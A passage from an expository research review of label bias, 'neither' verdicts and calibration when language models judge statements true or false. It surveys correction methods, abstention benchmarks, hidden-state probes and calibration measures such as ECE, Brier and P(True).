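Researchers described label bias several years before anyone linked it to a gap between a model's answers and its knowledge. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts with worked examples and found that the models preferred labels that were common among the examples, came near the end of the prompt, or were common words in the training text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On another task, with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Of these three biases, only the preference for common words carries over directly to zero-shot prompts, which have no worked examples.

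Zhao and colleagues introduced content-free correction, which divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for a placeholder such as "N/A". Holtzman and colleagues similarly divide by an option's probability without the question. In one prompt with two examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. With two labels, the correction therefore moves the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 61.8%, which is the same as subtracting $\ln(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.48$ from every margin. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They called it "contextual calibration", by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale, and distinguished it from making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

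Content-free correction assumes that a placeholder does not itself favour any label. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail on a task where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, which legitimately raises the probability of "yes". On this task, the correction reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81% to 57%.

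The same objection is stronger when the prompt offers "neither" as an option. If the placeholder statement is "N/A", "neither" is the best answer because the statement is too ambiguous to judge. A model that answers this way gives "neither" a high probability. Dividing by that probability to correct for bias then penalizes "neither" on every real statement, even though it was the right answer to the placeholder.

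Option order is another source of bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and moved all the correct answers to the same letter. Llama-30B normally scored 53.1%, but it scored 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. A model could favour A because of the letter or because it comes first, so the researchers removed the letters and had the models choose between the option texts. This usually reduced the bias a great deal. They concluded that a preference for particular letters was a main cause and that position had a smaller and less regular effect.

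Zheng and colleagues found that replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4 didn't reduce the bias much in GPT-3.5-turbo, the model they tested. Shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place didn't either, and it lowered the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about three percentage points. They had expected shuffling to make the prompt less natural, which supports the more innocent explanation of the drop in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's chat models.

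Their remedy, PriDe, treats the probability of each letter as the product of a general preference for that letter and the probability the model gives the content of the option next to it. PriDe rotates the options on about 5% of the questions so that every option appears with every letter, estimates the general preference from the results, and divides it out of the letter probabilities for the remaining questions. Rotating all the options wouldn't work for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's list, because "All of the above" and "None of the above" have to stay at the end, but one could rotate just the first four.

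In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in ten models on 279 tasks, using two scores. One measures how far a model's average label probabilities are from equal, and the other how much its accuracy differs between classes. The two scores can differ widely. A model that gives "yes" an average probability of 55% looks only slightly biased on the first score, but if it gives "yes" 55% on every input, it always answers "yes". The offset is therefore measured in standard deviations.

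Reif and Schwartz found substantial bias in every setting. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across the classes, but it often made the average probabilities less equal. Content-free correction substantially increased the bias of instruction-tuned models. Adding eight worked examples helped, but adding more made little difference.

### Correcting three labels

Zhou and colleagues estimated label bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs instead of a content-free placeholder. They averaged each label's probability over the batch, then divided the label's probability for each input by that average. This raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66% to 74%, whereas correction with a content-free placeholder lowered it to 62%. About ten inputs were enough for a useful estimate.

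This extends easily to "true", "false" and "neither". Take a statement with probabilities of 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17 for the three labels, and suppose the model's averages over the whole set are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 (all of these numbers are invented):

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for this statement | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Average over all statements | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
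| First row divided by second | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The model gave "false" the highest probability, but that probability was lower than usual for "false", while the probability of "true" was well above its usual level. The correction therefore changes the verdict from "false" to "true". This could help with a model like Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which overused "false" in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test. Abstentions should still depend on the original probabilities.

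The correction assumes that the three labels are equally common in the set, so that an unbiased model would have averages of one third each. If 60% of the statements really were false and 20% each were true and neither, then averages of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 would be no sign of bias at all. When the mix is known, one can allow for it by multiplying each ratio by the label's share $s_k$:

$$\text{score of label } k = s_k \times \frac{\text{probability of } k \text{ for this statement}}{\text{average probability of } k}$$

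With shares of 20%, 60% and 20%, this gives the original probabilities and the original verdict of "false". If "true" and "neither" statements are equally common, the verdict here is "true" unless more than about 52% of the statements are false.

In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data, "neither" is the correct label for about 24% of the statements about cities, 14% of those about medicines and 41% of those about word meanings. A correction that assumes every answer is equally common would therefore favour "neither" too much for medicines and too little for word meanings. These shares also come from human labels, so a correction towards them would treat a model's real ignorance about some cities as bias and remove it.

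Labelled examples remove the need to guess the mix of classes. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) draw a sample with equally many examples of each class, average each option's log probability over the sample, and subtract these averages from the options' log probabilities on all other items. They found that 100 examples usually gave stable results. The verdicts then depend on labelled data, although 100 examples is far fewer than the thousands of statements in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets.

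The gains from Bhatt and Ivanova's method depended on the task. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59% to 88% on a set of yes/no reading questions, but changed it by less than one percentage point on four-option knowledge questions, where the model initially showed less bias. Content-free correction lowered the same model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points on those knowledge questions, but on one three-label task it produced a gain of 12 points, compared with 5 for Bhatt and Ivanova's method.

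For options with several tokens each, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) combines an adjustment for length with content-free correction.

### What newer models still do

Label bias remains common in recent open models. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. On yes/no questions, the models leaned moderately towards "No", whereas Qwen3-0.6B leaned the other way on the logic task. The direction of the bias therefore can't be predicted from the answer format alone. On a three-label task with the answers 0, 1 and 2, the models strongly preferred 1, and Llama-3.1-8B never answered 2. Since 1 always meant "the first sentence implies the second", the models could have been favouring either the digit or its meaning. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones usually spread their answers more evenly.

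A correction made for one setting seldom worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded 10% of the time between models, 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets. A correction estimated from statements about cities therefore needs to be estimated again for statements about medicines or after any change to the prompt.

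Correction hardly reduces one kind of sensitivity to option order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, with the options in every rotation and the answers read from next-token probabilities. It measured separately how often a model's choice changed with the order and how strongly the changing answers favoured certain letters. Dividing out the preference for each letter spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters, but it removed almost none of the changes. These occurred mostly on questions where the top two options had nearly equal probabilities. Less accurate models also changed their answers more often (the Spearman correlation with accuracy was −0.95).

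Combining the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse removed about a third of the changes in the model's answers. However, some of the answers that stopped changing were wrong. If a model's probabilities for "true" and "false" are nearly tied, no correction for label bias can supply the missing evidence about which is right.

The remaining bias is small in frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of law-school admission questions, found no significant effect of option order on accuracy. Frontier models such as GPT-5 changed 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers when the options were shuffled. Small models changed 25% to 30%, but gains and losses in accuracy were about equal, which suggests unstable answers more than a bias toward one position.

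*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a remaining position preference in a different task, multiple-choice questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose the first of six options 4 percentage points too often and the last one 8 points too rarely. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no longer chose the first option too often, but they still chose the last one too rarely. The last two lines of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's prompt are "All of the above" and "None of the above". If the same bias occurred there, it would mainly reduce abstentions and have less effect on the choice between "true" and "false".

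## What a "neither" verdict means

A bias correction can make a model answer "neither" more or less often, but choosing the right amount requires knowing what the label covers. A model can have at least four different reasons for avoiding both "true" and "false":

| Reason | Example | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | A statement about an event after the model's training ended | Looking it up |
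| The evidence is balanced | "The Amazon is longer than the Nile", on which measurements disagree | Better measurements |
| The statement has no truth value (on one view) | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", with two invented names | Nothing |
| The statement is underspecified | "The city of Tripoli is located in Lebanon", when Libya has a Tripoli too | Asking which Tripoli the speaker means |

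The two "neither" options in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's prompt cover only missing information and underspecification. If a model has all the information about the conflicting river measurements, none of the prompt's options clearly fits.

"Neither" is also a reasonable answer to some of the statements labelled true or false. When a city name occurred in several countries, the researchers paired it with each of them. A statement placing Tripoli in Lebanon would therefore be labelled "true", and answering "too ambiguous" would count as an error. Their medical data also label "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" as true. PR-104 is an experimental cancer drug, so whether the statement is true depends on whether "indicated" implies regulatory approval.

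### A definition with two thresholds

For Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, a statement $\phi$ is "neither" when the model's knowledge, $K_M$, gives too little support to both $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$. The other two labels require enough support for one side:

$$\text{true:}\quad P(\phi \mid K_M) \ge \zeta \qquad\qquad \text{false:}\quad P(\neg\phi \mid K_M) \ge \xi$$

The thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$ can be any numbers above 0 and up to 1, and a great deal depends on them. Ordinary probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. If the two kinds of support did so as well, a statement with support $p$ would be "neither" when

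$$1 - \xi < p < \zeta$$

With both thresholds at 0.8, a "neither" verdict would cover every statement with support between 0.2 and 0.8, and would mean only that there is doubt about whether the statement is true or false. With both thresholds at 0.5, it would cover no statements.

The two researchers reject the assumption that support for a statement and support for its negation add up to 1. Under their definition, a model can have almost no support for either, such as 0.05 for Staakess being in Marbate and 0.05 for its not being there. They intend "neither" to apply in this way to statements about things the model never learned.

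The definition is about the model's knowledge, but the prompt's opening question is whether the statement is correct, which depends on the world. If a statement names the winner of an election held after training ended, the right label under the definition is "neither", even though the statement is either true or false. Only the answer option about insufficient knowledge refers to what the model knows.

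Lacking information about a city also doesn't guarantee a "neither" under this definition. One false statement in the data is "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador." A model that has no information about Dharān may still contain the information that there are about 195 countries. If it assigns them equal probability, its support for Ecuador is 1/195, or about 0.005, and its support for the negation is 0.995. The correct label is then "false". The label would be "neither" only if the definition excluded general odds of this kind from support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad seem to intend this exclusion when they place a city the model never encountered entirely outside its knowledge, but the formula doesn't include it.

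### Is a statement about an invented city false?

The invented names follow the letter patterns of real ones, and the statements containing them stand in for content the models could not have learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that someone still needs to check whether models represent such statements the same way as real unknown or ambiguous facts.

If a model treats Staakess as nonexistent, it has to classify a sentence whose names refer to nothing. Philosophers have disagreed about such sentences for over a century.

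In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell argued that "The present King of France is bald" makes three claims: there is a present King of France, there is only one, and he is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. Russell applied the same analysis to ordinary names, which he treated as shortened descriptions. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is then false, because it means roughly that there is exactly one city called Staakess and exactly one country called Marbate, and that the city is in the country.

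Russell's account gives the negated sentence two readings. If "not" applies to the whole claim, the sentence denies that there is a city Staakess in a country Marbate, and is true. If "not" applies only to the location, the sentence still claims that Staakess and Marbate exist, and is false.

P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that someone who uses such a sentence takes the king's existence for granted rather than asserting it. When there is no king, the question of whether the remark is true or false doesn't arise. On this view, neither the statement about Staakess nor its negation is true or false. Strawson later accepted that a sentence containing an expression that refers to nothing can seem plainly false if the sentence is about something else. "The city of Riga is located in Marbate" might be such a case, since it is about Riga. In the city data, however, every "neither"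 statement pairs an invented city with an invented country.

These accounts predict different pairs of answers, and some of the pairs also have less philosophical explanations:

| Basis of the verdict | "Staakess is located in Marbate" | "Staakess is not located in Marbate" |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, "not" applied to the whole claim | false | true |
| Russell, "not" applied to the location only | false | false |
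| Strawson | neither | neither |
| General odds against any particular location | false | true |
| No information, general odds ignored | neither | neither |
| Label bias towards "false" | false | false |

Across the three datasets, 3,101 of the neither statements are affirmative and 3,151 are negated. A model that followed Russell and applied "not" to the whole claim would answer "false" to the affirmative ones and "true" to the negated ones, and the scoring would count all these answers as errors. If the model answered every other statement correctly, its MCC would still be only 0.66 on the full set of city statements and 0.51 on the word meanings. A score in this range could therefore reflect a different convention for empty names rather than gaps in factual knowledge.

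Russell's view probably isn't the main explanation for the tested models' errors. In the first version of the study, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" to about a third of the "neither" statements about word meanings, which could reflect that view. But it also answered "false" to about a third of the true statements, which no theory of empty names can justify. A general preference for "false" explains both results. Counting the answers to affirmative and negated "neither" statements separately would show how many of the "false" answers Russell's view could explain.

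In a fair test, the prompt has to specify which convention applies. It could state that a claim about something nonexistent counts as "neither", or it could offer a separate option such as "The statement refers to something that does not exist." Without this, the score depends partly on whether the model follows the same convention as the researchers. A model could also interpret some invented names in a third way, as misspellings of real words. For example, it could read "candigemia", from a "neither" statement about medicines, as candidemia, a fungal infection of the blood, and judge the statement accordingly.

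### Doubt and a confident "neither"

Suppose a model gives two statements these option probabilities:

| | True | False | Neither | True, rescaled without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Statement B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the prompt offers only "true" and "false", statements A and B can look identical because the margin between the two answers is zero for both. Adding a "neither" option distinguishes them, because the model then assigns nearly all the probability to "neither" for A but splits it between "true" and "false" for B.

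The usual verdict rule, which picks the most probable option, treats statement B differently from the two-threshold definition. If the option probabilities measured support and both thresholds were 0.5, statement B would count as "neither", because "true" and "false" each have a probability of 0.45. Under the usual rule, the two options tie. Changing the probabilities slightly, to 0.46 for "true" and 0.44 for "false", would make the verdict "true", even though "true" would still have less than half the probability.

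Even with three options, the probabilities don't show why the model chose "neither". A model that is unsure whether a statement is true or false has good reason to answer "I do not have sufficient knowledge". A model with evenly balanced evidence could therefore produce either row of the table, by splitting its probability between "true" and "false" or by putting 0.90 on "neither". The 0.90 could also come from recognizing an invented name or from a tendency to choose "neither". In the first version of the study, for example, the base model Gemma-2-9b overused "neither" for cities and word meanings but overused "true" for medicines.

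The probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot represent the reasons for a "neither" verdict independently. For example, a model may be confident that a statement must be either true or false, and also that it doesn't know which. Expressing both would require high probabilities for "true or false" and for "don't know", but a higher probability for one leaves less for the other.

Asking several questions can recover information that a single question loses. A researcher could first ask whether Staakess exists, then whether the model has enough information to locate it, and only then whether the statement is true. Reporting the probabilities of the two "neither" options separately would also help. Asking about the negated statement would distinguish a Russellian "false" from a fixed preference for that answer. None of these checks requires access to hidden states, though each question can have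 its own label bias.

### Whether models abstain when they should

Models that write their answers freely often fail to abstain when a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The benchmark covers six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intentions. The Staakess question comes closest to a false premise, since asking where Staakess is assumes that it exists.

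Some of the questions came from existing tests. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems with background text before the final question and deleted that text, leaving too little information to answer the question. A language model then judged whether each reply abstained, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out what was missing. Its judgments were correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

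Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of known unknowns to almost zero on a medical dataset with incomplete patient information. Average recall hardly changed between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions weren't reliably better at abstaining. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less.

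Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, s1 and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite final answer, even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason at greater length generally made the problem worse. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention, so part of the failure came from models not being told that abstaining was acceptable.

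*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it isn't. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had no internal sign that the question was unanswerable. This suggests that when option probabilities are read after reasoning, "neither" could get a low probability even if the reasoning text mentions that information is missing.

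These results may underestimate what the option-probability method can do. A model writing freely has to abstain without being offered that option, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list "I do not have sufficient knowledge" among the answers. The benchmark tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, which newer systems have replaced, so its recall figures don't describe current frontier models. They are more relevant to the 16 models in the statement-judging study, which date from the same period.

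### Invented and fictional statements in the hidden states

Another problem is that models may not represent all "neither" statements the same way. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements about invented entities with statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The study used 16 open models and the same three subjects as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study.

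For each model and subject, the researchers trained a probe on hidden states to separate true statements from all others. They then moved one group of neither statements to the "true" side and retrained the probe. This changed the definition of "true" but not the model or its hidden states. They measured how many true test statements got a different verdict after retraining. As a control, they also moved random vectors, whose statistics matched those of real hidden states, to the "true" side.

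| What moved to the "true" side | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about invented entities | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

(The counts behind the 8.2% figure work out to 9.0%.) For word meanings, the original probes accepted 6,915 true statements across all the models. After the invented statements were added to the "true" side, the new probes rejected 3,233 of those 6,915, or 47%.

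Widening the definition of "true" makes a probe reject true statements because of where the statements sit among the hidden states. Dies and colleagues measured the distance between groups with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much one group's values would have to move to match another's. For cities, the average distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. Because the invented statements lie close to both the true and the false ones, a flat boundary that groups them with the true statements has to turn sharply, and can then leave some true statements on the wrong side. The fictional statements form a separate group, which the boundary can take in without turning much.

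The researchers attribute the difference to familiarity. Models have learned from stories to separate Bikini Bottom from real geography, but they have had no such training on Staakess. Spelling alone doesn't account for the result. Unlike the invented names, the fictional names have different letter patterns from real ones, but this difference was smallest for cities, where the fictional statements were farthest from the true ones.

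The size of the groups probably also contributed to the 40.6%. The word data contain 3,500 invented statements but only 2,469 true ones, so after the change most of the examples labelled "true" were invented. But group size can't explain the whole difference from fiction, because the word data also contain 2,448 fictional statements, almost as many as the true ones, and moving these had a much smaller effect.

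Dies and colleagues call the rejected statements "epistemic retractions" and see them as a sign that the model's representation of truth is fragile. That interpretation goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers changed the labels and trained a new classifier, so the model itself retracted nothing. The results more directly show that "neither" statements do not form a single compact group in the hidden states, and that a probe trained on one kind of "neither" statement may not classify another kind well.

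The two-threshold definition can also mislabel fiction. Many texts place Bikini Bottom in the Pacific, so a model's training may strongly support the statement that it is there. If so, the definition labels the statement "true" unless $K_M$ excludes what is true only in a story, while the human label is "neither". The researchers also tried moving only the fictional statements that are true within their stories, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas". This changed 1.0% of the verdicts for cities, 1.3% for medicines and 5.8% for word meanings, which was no more disruptive than moving all the fiction.

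### "Neither" as suspended belief

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) treat a probe's most probable label as the model's attitude to the statement. "True" means that the model believes the statement, "false" that it disbelieves it, and "neither" that it suspends belief. They applied this scheme to 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

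Statements about which the model suspends belief still count in their stability test, because the model has not ruled them out. To measure the stability of a belief P, they combine it with every other statement x that the model believes or suspends belief about, in the form "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these combinations in which the probe's probability of "true" stays above a threshold. If the probe labels the Staakess statement "neither", they test all the model's beliefs about cities against it, but if the probe labels it "false", as Russell would, they leave it out. The convention for empty names can therefore affect how stable the model's other beliefs appear.

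The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe labelled true. With three labels, this can be as low as about one third, so a statement with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 counts as a belief. The same probabilities would give "neither" under the two-threshold definition with both thresholds at 0.5.

The measure is still related to how models behave. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that had similar probabilities of "true" but different stability, and repeatedly challenged the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Average stability was also higher for cities (a median of 0.88 across models) than for medicines (0.71) or word meanings (0.74). These findings suggest that the probe's labels are informative about a model's commitments, but they don't show whether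 a particular "neither" reflects ignorance, balanced evidence or a name that refers to nothing.

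## Whether the probabilities behave as degrees of belief

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8. Softmax turns any set of logits into numbers that add up to 1, so that property alone doesn't justify reading 0.8 as 80% confidence. Evidence of calibration and coherence could. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 0.8 should be right across many statements. If it is coherent, the probabilities it gives related statements should be consistent. For example, it should give the negation of this statement 0.2, and rewording the statement should not change its probability.

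### Measuring calibration

In symbols, a classifier with verdict $\hat{y}$, right label $y$ and stated confidence $\text{conf}$ is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{conf} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, describe the two usual measures of how far a model falls short. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ verdicts into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score works on single verdicts, with $c_i = 1$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

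$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - p_i)^2$$

Suppose a hypothetical model gives 100 verdicts. Of the 60 it gives at 0.9, 48 (80%) are right, and of the 40 it gives at 0.6, 24 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the Brier score is 0.198. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the ECE to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.192, because the right and wrong verdicts in that group would still have the same probability.

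The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose a model gives half of its verdicts a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and 80% of each half are right. If each half has its own bin, the ECE is 0.1. If both halves share a single bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and the ECE is 0. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity to bin width among the measure's weaknesses, along with bins of very unequal size.

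A model with a low ECE on one set of statements may have a higher ECE on a harder set. Xia and colleagues found that the ECE of models' own answer probabilities fell as accuracy rose, as one would expect if a model's confidence stays about the same whatever the difficulty. A model that always gives 0.9 has an ECE of 0.05 where it is 85% accurate and 0.30 where it is 60% accurate. Good calibration on statements about large cities is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on statements about rare words.

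### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) to test whether a model can judge its own answers. They first sampled the model's answer to a question at a temperature of 1. In a new prompt, they repeated the question, showed the answer as a "Proposed Answer" and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematical word problems and short computer programs, using base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters.

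The first tests used ordinary multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was best when the models could see lettered options and had to give only a letter, and worse when they had to reproduce the text of an answer. When the 52-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a single proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

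Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. A similar bias could lower the probability of "neither" in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's prompt. However, the "neither" options there mention ignorance and ambiguity directly, and at least one model overused them.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models have this difficulty because their own answers are often close to the boundary between what they would accept and reject, or because they are overconfident about what they have written. Models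 of every size could separate right answers from wrong ones more easily when small models had written them, which supports the first explanation.

The judgments improved when the prompt showed other attempts at the same question. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and then ask whether James Monroe is right. Showing five samples helped considerably on short answers and less on programs and worked solutions. Part of the benefit may come from repetition, since Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once. If so, the technique would help little with an error that the model makes every time.

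In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before seeing any particular answer, a quantity they call P(IK), for "I know". Two results bear on whether such a number resembles a belief. It responded to evidence: for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about Idaho's. It was also partly specific to the model. The researchers compared two models of equal size with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right:

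| | Questions only A answered correctly | Questions only B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on its own questions, but only by about six percentage points. P(IK) could therefore have mostly measured how hard a question is for models in general.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They studied base models almost exclusively and expected models with further training to be less well calibrated. Their tests can't separate the truth from what people say, because pretraining teaches models to imitate human writing and the questions have answers that people already know. They did not consider models that have learned to deceive, and they evaluated self-judgment on only a handful of tasks.

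### What later training does to calibration

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.7 in cases where "true" follows 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value for those cases.

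In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build a theory of calibration on this fact. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind, such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%", would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes such adjustments when they are easy to learn, and support this assumption with weaker proofs and experiments. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model has information about its likely answer before it starts writing. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models that reason first or whose later training used a different objective.

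Training a model with rewards for good answers can move its probabilities away from what its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports "true" at 60%, and the model gets one point for each correct answer. If it draws its answers in proportion to the evidence, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers "true", it will be right 60% of the time. Training for the reward therefore pushes the probability of "true" towards 1, though the evidence hasn't changed.

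The best-known comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), plots GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D against how often each option was right on part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The points for the pretrained model lie close to the diagonal of perfect calibration. After post-training, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.007 to 0.074. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. Answers given a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

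Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

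Among three models descended from Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate suitable responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version that had also gone through preference training was much worse. Imitation training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, unlike preference training, which may help explain the difference. The term "chat model" therefore covers several kinds of training that affect the probabilities differently.

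These experiments used sampled answers and prompts with five worked examples, so their calibration results may not carry over to option probabilities from a zero-shot prompt. For example, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to almost every question in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, although half of the right answers were NO. It could be calibrated on that test only if nearly all its probabilities for YES were close to 50%.

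Some of this miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model looked badly miscalibrated on three tests but became fairly well calibrated on all of them at a temperature of 2.5. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to adjust a post-trained model's, without labelled examples. On a set of medical questions, this lowered the ECE of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 0.25 to 0.05. With a small base model, Gemma-3-12B, as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.07. Neither method corrects label bias, because raising the temperature makes a model less confident in the answer it favours but doesn't change which answer that is.

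### Reasoning, and confidence stated in words

When a model reasons before it answers, its confidence depends on when it is measured. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability of success given only the question, $P(c = 1 \mid x)$, from the probability that a particular answer is right once the model has written its reasoning and that answer. Both can be useful, but measuring one is a poor way to check the other.

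Option probabilities read after the reasoning can easily be overconfident. The model described earlier, which judged one statement 20 times, gave a probability of 0.99 to "false" in 13 runs and 0.99 to "true" in 7. At most 13 of the 20 verdicts can be right, so its accuracy on this statement is at most 65%, while its confidence is 99%. Nakkiran and colleagues found the reverse problem for confidence based on agreement between runs. When base models reasoned through school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, so the models looked underconfident.

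One can also ask the model, in a separate question after its reasoning and answer, whether the answer is correct. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses this method, known as P(True), and takes the confidence to be the token probability of "yes", rescaled over "yes" and "no". *EpiCaR* calls this "verbalized confidence", but the term more often means a percentage or a phrase that the model writes out. Anyone comparing published results has to check which of the two a study measured.

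Reasoning seems to improve the confidence estimates that models write out. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) argues this and links the improvement to how these models work through a problem slowly, using phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that other models rarely produce. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models that wrote more text gave better calibrated percentages.

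Studies disagree on whether written confidence is better than token probabilities. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models not specially trained to express confidence tend to repeat a few values, which separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one earlier study that favours written scores and another that favours token probabilities for less common questions. It finds that which method does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical.

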